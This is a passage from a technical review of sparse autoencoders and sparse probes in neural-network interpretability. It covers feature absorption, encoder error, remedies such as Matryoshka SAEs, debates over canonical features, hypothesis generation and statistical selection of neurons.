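The non-identifiability argument is sounder. The loss is zero whenever the autoencoder exactly reconstructs each feature direction presented alone, and it can combine several latents to do so. The argument includes an example with four features in which the loss is about zero and none of the learned directions matches a true one. This cannot happen if only one latent may be active, because a single latent can reproduce $\varphi_i$ only if its decoder direction is parallel to $\varphi_i$. The ambiguity therefore depends on the sparsity level as well as the number of latents.

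The approximation also limits what the theory explains. Its error is at most the largest possible reconstruction error times the square of the average number of active features, so the bound is informative only if that average is well below one. The paper's benchmark has 1,000 features that each occur on 1% of inputs, so ten are active on average and the bound is 100 times the largest possible reconstruction error.

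The theorem on absorption has another gap. It shows that if an encoder can give each parent a single latent for all its children, then an encoder can also move one child to a latent of its own. It doesn't show that training favours the second arrangement, and its loss has no L1 term that could provide a reason. The calculation with 0.050 and 0.044 does provide a reason to expect that preference.

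### Failures that follow from the population objective

*Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines which failures would remain if data, optimisation and architecture were not limiting. It studies the population objective, which is the loss averaged over the true distribution of activations. It finds that merging and splitting are static properties of this objective. Absorption and differences between random seeds arise in sequence, as features learned earlier change what is left to reconstruct.

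The central quantity is how much of the unexplained part of an activation projects above the sparsity threshold. With an L1 penalty, one can derive it directly. If $r$ is the unexplained part, a new latent with unit direction $d$ lowers the loss by

$$\max\!\big(\langle d, r\rangle - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\big)^2 .$$

Suppose that two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 4% of inputs and together on 1%, and that $\lambda = 0.4$. A latent for either feature alone lowers the average loss by $0.05 \times 0.8^2 = 0.032$. A latent halfway between them lowers it by about 0.035, so the merged direction is the better first choice. If the features were independent and each still occurred on 5% of inputs, they would occur together on only 0.25%. The merged latent would then lower the loss by about 0.028, which is less than the 0.032 from a single-feature latent.

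This calculation adds one latent at a time, but an SAE trains all its latents together. Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with two latents recovered two correlated features, so joint training can separate features that the first latent would merge if trained alone. With a strict parent and child, the absorbed dictionary also minimises the joint loss, so joint training does not prevent absorption, whatever order the SAE learns in.

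An extra latent can cause errors even when features are independent. Suppose two such features, each with a fixed strength of 1, each occur on 10% of inputs. The true dictionary has an average L1 norm of 0.200. Adding a third latent for inputs with both features lowers this to 0.194 and keeps reconstruction perfect, but the two original latents no longer activate on those inputs. If the features were "red" and "triangle", the SAE would have added a latent for "red triangle". With enough latents, the objective would favour a separate one for every recurring combination.

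The ICML paper also distinguishes recovering a feature's direction from recovering its activation pattern, the set of inputs on which the feature is present. Neither implies the other in general. In the absorption example, the parent's latent has exactly the right decoder direction but the wrong activation pattern, and the reverse is true of the child's latent. The two kinds of recovery coincide under special conditions, such as when the activations relevant to a latent mostly contain a single feature.

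### The encoder's share of the error

Some wrong codes come from the encoder even when the dictionary is correct. An SAE relies on amortised inference, in which one learned function replaces a separate optimisation for each activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes SAEs in these terms and measures the cost as the amortisation gap. For a learned dictionary $D$ and an L1 penalty, one can write the gap as

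$$\mathbb E\Big[\ell\big(y, \mathrm{enc}(y)\big) - \min_{z \ge 0}\ell(y, z)\Big], \qquad \ell(y,z) = \|y - Dz\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

The gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code for essentially every activation. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear map and one nonlinearity must have a non-zero gap, even on problems that compressed sensing can solve.

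The triangle from Cui and colleagues' work makes the reason visible. Take three directions in a plane,

$$\varphi_1 = (1, 0), \qquad \varphi_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad \varphi_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),$$

and let at most two features be active, with positive strengths. Every activation $y = (y_1, y_2)$ then has exactly one such code, and minimising the L1 norm finds it. When features 1 and 2 are active, the strength of feature 1 is $y_1 + y_2/\sqrt3$. When features 1 and 3 are active, it is $y_1 - y_2/\sqrt3$. A latent with a single ReLU applies the same linear function wherever it is active, so it cannot compute both. No choice of weights and offsets fixes this. The exact encoder would need $|y_2|$, which takes a second nonlinearity.

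The features can also be wrong when the encoder is optimal. In the absorption example, the encoder returns the best possible code for the absorbed dictionary, so without shrinkage the amortisation gap is zero. A perfect sparse-coding algorithm would also leave the parent's latent inactive. A better encoder can therefore fix the triangle example but not absorption. Telling the two faults apart requires holding the dictionary fixed and comparing encoders. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* did this and found that a separate algorithm nearly doubled the support overlap of one SAE.

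*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (ICLR 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the error in the codes, which can remain even when the dictionary is correct. The upper bound depends on the dictionary's coherence and on sparsity. For example, if the encoder simply projects the input onto each feature's true direction, the error in each reading is at most the coherence times the sum of the other features' strengths. With a coherence of 0.1 and five other features of strength 1, the maximum error is 0.5. With 31 others, it is 3.1, several times the signal, although the interference will usually cancel in part.

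According to the lower bound, another part of the error comes from instability when the SAE maps back and forth between codes and activations. The paper adds a penalty that makes the latents more self-consistent without changing the architecture, and reports better recovery on synthetic and real datasets. The penalty addresses codes, so one should not expect it to remove a preference for the wrong dictionary.

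### What the remedies repair

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which arranges the latents in nested groups and trains each group to reconstruct the activation on its own. In the parent and child example, suppose the inner group contains only the parent's latent. If that latent is inactive on joint inputs, the inner reconstruction has an average error of 0.0200. If it is active along $\varphi_1$ on all inputs, the error is 0.0100, so absorption no longer lowers the loss. But the inner group is itself a very narrow SAE, and the hedged direction at 17° has an even lower error of 0.0070. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs trade absorption for hedging.

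They propose weighting the groups' losses. Absorption puts a negative amount of the child into the parent's encoder and hedging puts in a positive amount, so the right weight makes the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner loss gave nearly perfect latents. This test started at the correct solution, so it checks only whether training stays there, not whether it would find it. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight suited all three. At the best value, 0.17, the parent's latent still hedged towards the most common child, and the rarest child's latent still absorbed a little.

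On Gemma-2-2B, they trained SAEs with five nested groups of 128 to 32,768 latents and multiplied the weight by a constant factor from each group to the next smaller one. A factor of about 0.75 did better than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several benchmarks, including tests of how well single latents predict labelled concepts. Results on one benchmark, which tests removing spurious concepts, improved at higher factors instead, and they could not explain why.

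Penalizing the number of active latents instead of their L1 norm avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes, but it strengthens the incentive for absorption. In the running example, absorption lowers the average number of active latents by 20%, from 0.050 to 0.040, while it lowers the L1 norm by 12%. In practice, Chanin and colleagues found absorption with L1, TopK and the thresholded latents of Gemma Scope.

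Tang and colleagues propose feature anchoring, which adds outside information by tying some latents to known directions, such as the average activation for a labelled class. On their benchmark, this raised a TopK SAE's recovery of the unanchored features from 84.9% to 87.6%, at a cosine similarity threshold of 0.95. The gain is modest even though the anchors were true features, which nobody has for a language model.

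One can also leave the absorption in place and look for signs of it. An absorbed parent has encoder weights near $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$ but a decoder direction of $\varphi_1$. Chanin and colleagues suggest that this mismatch might reveal which features form a hierarchy, but they caution that it can have other causes.

### Levine's open problem

These results cover particular arrangements of features. In open problem MAIS-03, Levine asks for a general rule for activations from the linear model with noise and correlated supports. The rule would determine when every minimiser of the L1-penalised loss, over dictionaries of unit directions, recovers the true directions and when it instead merges features that occur together. It should depend on the coherence, sparsity, sample size and correlations between supports.

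In the parent and child example, the coherence is zero, at most two features are active, there is no noise and data are unlimited, yet every minimiser with two latents contains the merged direction. Low coherence, high sparsity and low noise therefore cannot compensate for a bad correlation between supports.

The calculation for a child feature that sometimes occurs alone also shows that, with non-negative codes and any fixed $\lambda$ above zero, the minimiser tilts slightly away from the true features if two features ever occur together. Exact recovery therefore fails even for nearly independent features, so a useful theorem would have to bound the angle of the error. Codes whose signs are symmetric and independent avoid the tilt, because the gain on $\varphi_1 + \varphi_2$ cancels the loss on $\varphi_1 - \varphi_2$. Many classical theorems assume such codes, but the codes of a standard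 SAE are never negative.

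## The view that useful features need not be the true ones

Absorption and merging are errors only if a true dictionary exists and the user needs it. Some researchers doubt that a network has one privileged set of features. Others take no position on that and argue that even a wrong dictionary can be a good source of hypotheses, as long as someone then tests them by other means.

### Is there a privileged set?

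In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into simpler ones). They compared SAEs of different widths, mostly on one layer of the small language model GPT-2, to look for missing features and for latents that combine simpler ones.

Leask and colleagues copy latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one and measure the change in reconstruction error, a method they call stitching. This is possible because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions, one per latent. The error falls if the latent adds information that the narrow SAE lacked, and rises if the narrow SAE already had that information, because the reconstruction now includes it twice. They found that a latent's cosine similarity with the most similar latent in the narrow SAE predicts fairly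 well whether the error will rise or fall, with a cutoff near 0.7. By that standard, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart in an SAE half as wide. Adding all the unmatched latents to the narrower SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

The narrower SAE was clearly incomplete. But it had only 768 latents, so stitching would give the same result if GPT-2 had a true list of several thousand features. We therefore can't tell from stitching whether such a list exists.

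Leask and colleagues tested atomicity by training a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents and represented each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four of them. A latent for Albert Einstein was decomposed into components for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. As a check, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's components and asked it which of five latents had those components. It answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

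Leask and colleagues attribute such composites to the sparsity penalty. The penalty can favour one latent for each coloured shape, such as "red triangle", even if the network has separate features for colour and shape. Composite latents are therefore evidence more about the training objective than about the network. The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and whatever is specific to Einstein may be in the remaining 45%. The researchers say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several widths and picking the one that suits the task.

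Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a privileged set of features exists. They assume that every activation is an exact sum of at most $K$ features from a well-conditioned dictionary, and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with richly varied strengths. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other well-conditioned dictionary can reconstruct all the activations with fewer than $K$ active features, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least $2K$. Like the older uniqueness theorems, this one requires varied combinations, so it does not apply to the coloured shapes, where no shape is both red and blue.

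They also prove that, under further conditions on the data and with the right sparsity level, a dictionary that is too small should still recover the most common features, and a larger one should keep those and add rarer ones. They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, a standard method without sparsity. Some general features disappeared as the SAE grew, then came back at even larger widths.

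This is decent evidence that a dictionary is not an arbitrary product of its width. It's weaker evidence that the persistent features are the true ones, since an error that the objective favours at every width would persist too. The return of general features is harder to explain as such an error, because the researchers measured it against known hierarchies, such as places and species.

### Generating hypotheses from a dictionary

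The other argument does not need a privileged set at all. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, start from texts with a label, such as headlines and how many clicks they received, and look for concepts that predict the label. Their method has three steps, followed by a test on new data:

1. Train a TopK SAE on vectors that represent the texts.
2. Use a lasso to select a fixed number of latents that predict the label.
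3. Show a language model texts that activate each selected latent strongly or weakly, and have it describe the difference in words, for example "mentions being surprised or shocked".

For the test, a language model marks which held-out texts fit each description, and a regression checks whether those marks predict the label. This last stage does not use the SAE.

A short inequality explains why the method can work. Let $Z$ be 1 when a latent is active and 0 otherwise, let $\hat Z$ be 1 when a text fits the description, and let the label $Y$ lie between 0 and 1. Define the separation of $Z$ as

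$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb E[Y \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb E[Y \mid Z = 0]\,\big| ,$$

and define $S(\hat Z)$ in the same way. Movva and colleagues prove that

$$\big|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min\{\text{precision},\ \text{recall}\}}{\min\{\Pr(\hat Z = 0),\ \Pr(Z = 0)\}} ,$$

where precision and recall measure how well the description and the latent agree. Suppose that a latent is active on 10% of headlines and has a separation of 0.30, and that the description also fits 10%. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the bound is 0.11, so the description has a separation of at least 0.19. If they are 0.7, the bound is 0.33 and guarantees nothing. No true dictionary appears anywhere in the inequality. A latent that mixes two features is fine if a phrase describes it accurately and it predicts the label.

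Movva and colleagues compared their method with a topic model (BERTopic) and two methods that rely more heavily on language models. Each method produced 20 hypotheses per dataset. The table shows how many stayed significant on held-out texts in a joint regression corrected for multiple tests. The last column gives the cost of generating hypotheses from the speeches.

| Method | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Congressional speeches | Total of 60 | Cost |
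|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE method | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

Much of the lead comes from the headlines; on restaurant reviews it is 15 to 12. In a separate test with known answers, the label depended on five topics of encyclopedia articles. The SAE method found two exactly, while its other three hypotheses were slightly too broad or too narrow. One described roads in New York State when the true topic was roads in the Northeast. The method partly failed to recover the true topics, but a researcher would still have found its hypotheses useful.

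The held-out test can confirm that a concept predicts clicks, but if the lasso left out the concept that matters, a correlated one can also predict them. This is a familiar problem in sparse regression. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), an economics paper, combines SAE-generated hypotheses with formal statistical tests of many concepts at once. The tests make chance findings less likely, but they don't by themselves distinguish a cause from a concept that is only correlated with it.

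### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) generalise from such results in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. They argue that SAEs have done badly when the user names a concept in advance and wants to detect it or steer a model towards it. For example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that SAEs had no advantage over simple baselines in probing. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs have done well when the user is looking for an unknown concept, as in the question "what predicts clicks?".

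Peng, Movva and colleagues give two reasons for this view. First, an SAE can suggest concepts nobody has thought of. A detector that uses the activation directly can't do this, though it has an advantage at detection because the SAE's code contains no more information than the activation it came from. Second, once an SAE has suggested a concept, researchers can label the data for it directly and discard the latent, so an unreliable latent does little harm.

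Suppose, for example, that 4% of texts are in a Romance language, including 1% in French. If absorption stops the general Romance-language latent from activating on French, it is active on only 3% of texts. If a language model describes the latent as "text in a Romance language", direct labelling finds the full 4% and corrects the error. If the description is "Romance language other than French", the hypothesis is too narrow but still testable.

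However, the correction doesn't work for concepts that have no latent in the SAE's dictionary, because the SAE produces no hypotheses about them to test. So a wrong dictionary is tolerable when it produces false leads that a test can reject, but much less so when the conclusion depends on concepts it left out.

Claims of absence are the clearest case. Someone who sees that the general latent is inactive on a French text and concludes that the network doesn't represent "Romance language" there would be wrong, and the SAE's output wouldn't reveal the mistake. Claims that a list of features is complete fail in the same way, as the 657 unmatched latents show. This matters when searching for undesirable behaviour in language models, which Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend and which counts as discovering unknown concepts. Any bad behaviour found can be checked directly, but a report that the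 search found nothing is a claim about the whole dictionary.

Edits meant to change a single concept also need accurate latents. Switching off the absorbed French latent removes "Romance language" along with "French". Switching off the general "Romance language" latent on a French text does nothing, because it was already inactive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review that recommends treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, proposes three tests for such edits. Removing a feature should remove the concept from the model's responses (necessity), activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour (sufficiency), and the effect should match that concept (specificity). The first two are fairly easy to check, but specificity is harder because a tester can only look for side effects on the other concepts she thinks of.

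Discovery can also require precise latents. Peng, Movva and colleagues describe a study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic of a language model writing a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with "rabbit". The researchers inferred that the model had planned the rhyme in advance and confirmed this by intervening on the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues concede that a latent that responded to all animals would have made it difficult to tell whether the model had planned the rhyme.

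Being able to check the claim without trusting the dictionary therefore seems to matter more than whether the concept is known.

### The replication objection

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, object that usefulness is not enough if each training run yields a different dictionary, and they cite overlaps as low as 30% for standard SAEs. A second team can't easily replicate an explanation that uses latents its own SAE lacks, and it has to interpret the new latents from scratch. When an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders can't inspect the examples behind a feature, so finding the feature again in other runs is one of the few reasons to trust it.

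The objection is weak against Movva and colleagues' work on headlines, because "Mentions being surprised or shocked" is an English phrase that another team can test without an SAE. It is much stronger against a claim that latent A activates latent B, because that claim has no meaning outside one dictionary unless someone can identify the same two features elsewhere.

Consistency is also a weaker goal than recovering the true features. In the strict parent and child example, well-trained SAEs with two latents would all learn the same absorbed dictionary, which is wrong. Song and colleagues found in synthetic data that agreement between runs tracked recovery of the true directions, but the active features in that data were random and the SAE had the right width and sparsity.

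### Where the laboratories stood

Researchers originally wanted SAEs to recover a model's true features. The field survey Shallow Review, in *Sparse Coding*, describes the aim as a principled decomposition of activations into atomic components, to identify deception and other misbehaviour, and estimates that 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on it. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

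In *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and that the team was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment". In the comments, a team member added that several other applications had also failed, and listed absorption, composition and missing features among the reasons. They thought most of the good applications were in hypothesis generation and discovery.

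That December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader shift at Google DeepMind from complete reverse-engineering to work that researchers can validate on current models. The team's members had not abandoned SAEs. Nanda and Smith supervised *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, published that August, which treats latents as tags for properties of a text and uses them to compare the outputs of different models. It found, for example, that Grok 4 was more careful than other frontier models to state its assumptions.

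At Anthropic, Lindsey and colleagues continued in 2025 to use sparse dictionaries to explain how a model produces its answers. Their colleague Sam Marks, speaking for himself in the discussion of the DeepMind post, was content to call SAEs a tool for "fancy clustering" with a loose link to the model's mechanisms. But he disputed that the probing results counted against SAEs in particular, arguing that even a perfect decomposition into understandable features might not make a sparse probe generalise better than an ordinary one. The DeepMind team member replied that a large gap in performance still suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

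Marks also attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. He saw more value in cases where people know which concept they want to remove but have no labelled data that isolates it. His example is a classifier of short biographies that uses gender as a spurious cue. A person can identify the gender latents by reading their descriptions and switch them off. He conceded that deleting gendered words also works well on that task. Harder cases may have no such shortcut, and checking the edit directly would require the same labels that are missing.

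## Whether a sparse probe locates a concept

A sparse probe avoids the hardest part of dictionary learning, because someone has already labelled the concept. But researchers often want to conclude more than that the probe predicts the label. They may want to say which neurons or latents carry the concept, or that the network uses them. A probe can predict well from the wrong neurons, and even when it finds the right ones, the network may not use them.

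Finding the right neurons is a problem of recovering the support of a regression, which is the set of neurons with nonzero true coefficients. The neurons and the label both depend on the text, and the neurons don't generate the label, so the true coefficients are the ones that would fit best with unlimited labelled data. A neuron with a true coefficient of zero can still respond strongly to the concept if the other neurons already supply the same information.

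### Which theorems apply to probes

If a researcher uses a consistent method, such as BIC or the adaptive lasso, to select neurons for a linear probe from a fixed set, the probability of keeping an irrelevant neuron tends to zero as the number $N$ of labelled texts grows. The probe is then a sparsity-tuned estimator, and Leeb and Pötscher's theorem implies that its maximal scaled risk grows without bound. Applying the theorem to probes is a short inference, since Leeb and Pötscher wrote about regression in general. They prove it for predictors with fixed values but note that it also holds for random ones, such as activations on a random sample of texts.

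The linear version assumes noise with a smooth density, which suits a graded label such as a sentiment score. A logistic probe usually suits yes-or-no labels better. Leeb and Pötscher extend their result to any model that is locally asymptotically normal, which logistic regression is under standard conditions. In such a model, if the coefficients change by $u/\sqrt N$ for a fixed $u$, the log-likelihood ratio approaches a normal distribution that doesn't depend on $N$. This gives the contiguity needed for the proof. For balanced classes and uncorrelated neurons of variance one that are only weakly related to the label, each coefficient has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt N$, so the coefficients that the probe eventually stops finding are fixed multiples of that. The argument applies only to finite coefficients, so it doesn't cover a neuron that separates the two classes perfectly.

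Many published probes fall outside the theorem because the researcher fixes the number of neurons, $k$, in advance. If $k = 16$ and the label depends on three neurons, the probe includes 13 irrelevant ones no matter how many labels there are, so it isn't sparsity-tuned. The worst-case error in its coefficients can even be small. Suppose the neurons are uncorrelated, at most $k$ of them matter, and the probe keeps the $k$ largest estimates. It drops a relevant neuron only if noise alone gives some irrelevant neuron a larger estimate, so the dropped coefficient is at most about twice the largest noise term.

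If more than $k$ neurons matter, however, the error never disappears. With $k = 1$ and true coefficients of 0.3 and 0.2, the probe omits the second neuron in almost every large sample. The probe's scaled squared error is then about $0.04N$, which grows with $N$ even though the true coefficients stay fixed.

### Weak neurons among many candidates

A probe on 4,096 neurons with 1,000 labelled texts is also outside the theorem, which keeps the number of predictors fixed while the sample grows. But we can calculate directly what happens to a weak neuron. Let the neurons be uncorrelated with variance one, and let the noise have a standard deviation of one, including whatever the other neurons contribute to the label. A threshold at about the size of the largest noise term is then

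$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 4096}{1000}} \approx 0.13 .$$

The standard error is 0.032, so the threshold is 4.1 standard errors from zero. A neuron with a true coefficient of 0.08 is only 2.5 standard errors from zero, so the probe drops it 94% of the time. In the other 6% of cases, noise raises its estimate by at least about 0.05, so the estimate is at least 60% too high.

Lowering the threshold to 0.08 would keep the neuron half the time, but about 47 irrelevant neurons would also pass. Using more labels is better. With the threshold adjusted to the sample size, the neuron passes half the time with 2,600 labels and 95% of the time with 5,100.

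The same calculation applies to ranking neurons by the difference between their average activations in the two classes. If the classes are balanced and the labels are −1 and 1, the estimated coefficient is half that difference.

Dropping one such neuron barely reduces accuracy, because it accounts for only 0.64% of the label's variance. But suppose the label depends on 100 neurons, each with a coefficient of 0.08. Together they account for 64% of the variance, yet only about six pass the threshold, and those six account for about 4%. The sparse probe would miss most of the concept, although a dense probe with enough data could predict it well.

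Gurnee and colleagues may have encountered something like this when they looked for a neuron that detects false statements. Sparse probes did poorly. Accuracy kept improving as the probe used more neurons, up to about 1,024, where it reached 90% on the best layer. They suspect the probe detected some kind of confusion at an unexpected statement rather than falsehood itself.

### How a correlated neuron takes the place of the right one

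When neurons are correlated, a probe can select one that predicts the label only because it is correlated with a relevant neuron. Suppose the label depends on neuron 1 with a coefficient of 0.2, and neuron 2 has a true coefficient of zero but a correlation of 0.95 with neuron 1. Their covariances with the label are then 0.20 and 0.19. With 1,000 labels and a label variance of one, the difference between the two estimated covariances has a standard error of 0.01, so neuron 2 has the larger estimate in about one dataset in six.

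More data would eventually correct that mistake, but wouldn't help in the earlier example that violates the irrepresentable condition. There $a_3$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the relevant predictors, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Its covariance with the label is 1.2, while theirs is 1, so a probe limited to one neuron selects $a_3$ even with unlimited data. An exact search over single neurons also selects $a_3$, because it is the best single predictor. With two neurons allowed, ranking selects $a_3$ and one of the others, which together explain a variance of 1.56, while exact search finds $a_1$ and $a_2$, which explain 2. Starting from all three neurons and discarding the one with the smallest coefficient also gives the right pair.

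Ranking can also discard a relevant neuron. If two neurons have a correlation of 0.6 and true coefficients of 1 and −0.6, the covariance of the second with the label is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Adding the second neuron to the first raises the explained variance from 0.41 to 0.64, but a filter based on class averages would remove it, and an exact search run after the filter couldn't select it.

### What prediction accuracy reveals about the selection

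Gurnee and colleagues compared selection methods on more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The features included natural and programming languages, parts of speech, compound words and facts about people. The table gives each method's running time in seconds and its F1 score on held-out data for the best layer, averaged over models and features.

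| Selection method | One neuron | Eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Largest coefficients of an L1-penalised probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information with the label | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With one neuron, the simplest ranking predicted about as well as exact search, and with eight it predicted only slightly worse. But to save time, Gurnee and colleagues let exact search choose from only the 50 neurons with the largest differences between class averages, while the other methods chose from the top 1,024. Exact search also often hit its one-minute limit before it could prove that it had found the best subset.

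The scores are so similar that accuracy is a poor guide to which selection is correct. The methods may often have selected the same neurons, but we can't tell from the scores. Eight random neurons reach 0.755, which suggests that information about these features is widespread, at least among the neurons that pass the filter.

Given Wainwright's sample sizes, a sparse probe might do especially well when labels are scarce, if a concept depends strongly on a few weakly correlated latents. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE latents are better predictors than the activations on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including grammaticality, the sport an athlete plays and whether a headline made the front page. For each task, they ranked the latents of public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B by the difference between class averages, then fitted a logistic probe with an L1 penalty to the top 16 or 128.

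The baselines were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, all applied directly to the activations. For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score, as a practitioner might, and recorded its score on test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test scores measures how much the SAE probes contribute, and choosing the method on validation data keeps the selection from inflating those scores.

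With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder:

- They cut the training set to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- For eight tasks, they changed the test texts, for example by translating them.

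SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions, although they did better on some individual datasets. For flipped labels and changed texts, where validation scores are unreliable, the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression. A replication on Llama-3.1-8B, which left out the changed texts, gave similar results.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset when they took each latent's maximum over all tokens of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, and the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they added a baseline that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. They also tried converting latents to on-or-off values, which Gallifant and colleagues had found helpful, but got worse results.

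These experiments are good evidence against using current SAE probes for detection, but weaker evidence about whether the latents match true features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even the true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. Scores on almost every dataset also kept rising as they added latents. That could mean concepts are spread over many latents, but extra latents can also help by standing in for something the dictionary lacks.

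### Concepts that the dataset cannot tell apart

No selection method can distinguish two concepts that always have the same label in the training data. In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one latent identified each of three news topics with an AUC (the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one) of about 0.99. It also separated short texts from long ones with an AUC of 1.00, and the researchers concluded that it was responding to length. Another latent distinguished human from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. In that dataset, machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, and human texts more often ended in a space. Ordinary logistic regression had used the same cue.

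The negative examples therefore matter as much as the positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "social security", using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. Many single neurons separated these examples almost perfectly, but on a wider range of text the same neurons also activated for many unrelated phrases. The summed activations of three neurons still separated "social security" from almost everything else, because each neuron activated for a mostly different set of unrelated phrases. This is evidence for superposition, and it shows that a nearly perfect probe on one neuron doesn't mean that the neuron responds only to that concept.

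Even with random negative examples, it can be easy to miss that a neuron also responds to something rare. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95 for detecting the titles of scientific papers, yet titles made up fewer than half of its activations in the raw counts. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the negative examples to affect the score.

Gurnee and colleagues were therefore careful about claims for single neurons. Their best candidates for monosemantic neurons, which respond to only one feature, were neurons for the context of a whole passage, such as French or Go code, mostly in middle layers. The French neuron was also active on French names in other languages. They call these neurons "seemingly monosemantic" and say that proof would require a definition of "French" and a search through billions of tokens for rare exceptions. They also warn that a concept may require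 several neurons without being in superposition. "Athlete", for instance, might be the union of separate neurons for each sport.

SAE latents have the same problem. One latent reached an AUC of 0.999 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent was not active on the French phrase. The English training data couldn't separate the idea of a living room from the English words for it. Of the eight latents they examined, the one that did best on the French sentences, with an AUC of 0.65, had a description that mentioned laboratory equipment.

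A latent can also track a concept better than the labels do. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that one latent often differed from the labels and was often right. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. Where the vote and the label differed, the latent matched the vote more often than a logistic probe on the activations did. Selecting purely for agreement with the original labels would have counted these matches against the latent.

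### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Searching thousands of latents will turn up some that predict the label by chance. Enkhbayar addresses this with knockoffs, a method by Barber, Candès and others that limits the expected share of irrelevant latents among those selected (the false discovery rate). A latent counts as irrelevant if the label is independent of it given the other candidates.

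For each candidate latent, the method generates a synthetic copy without looking at the labels. The copies must be so similar to the originals that swapping any latents with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all latents and copies unchanged. A logistic regression with an L1 penalty then uses the originals and copies together. With $\beta_j$ as the coefficient of latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ as that of its copy, the score is

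$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| .$$

An irrelevant latent and its copy are interchangeable, so its score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores at or below $-t$ therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant latents score at least $t$. For a target rate $q$, the method selects all latents with scores of at least $\tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ for which

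$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \;\le\; q .$$

If 40 latents score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or less, the ratio is $(3 + 1)/40 = 0.1$, which meets a target of 10%.

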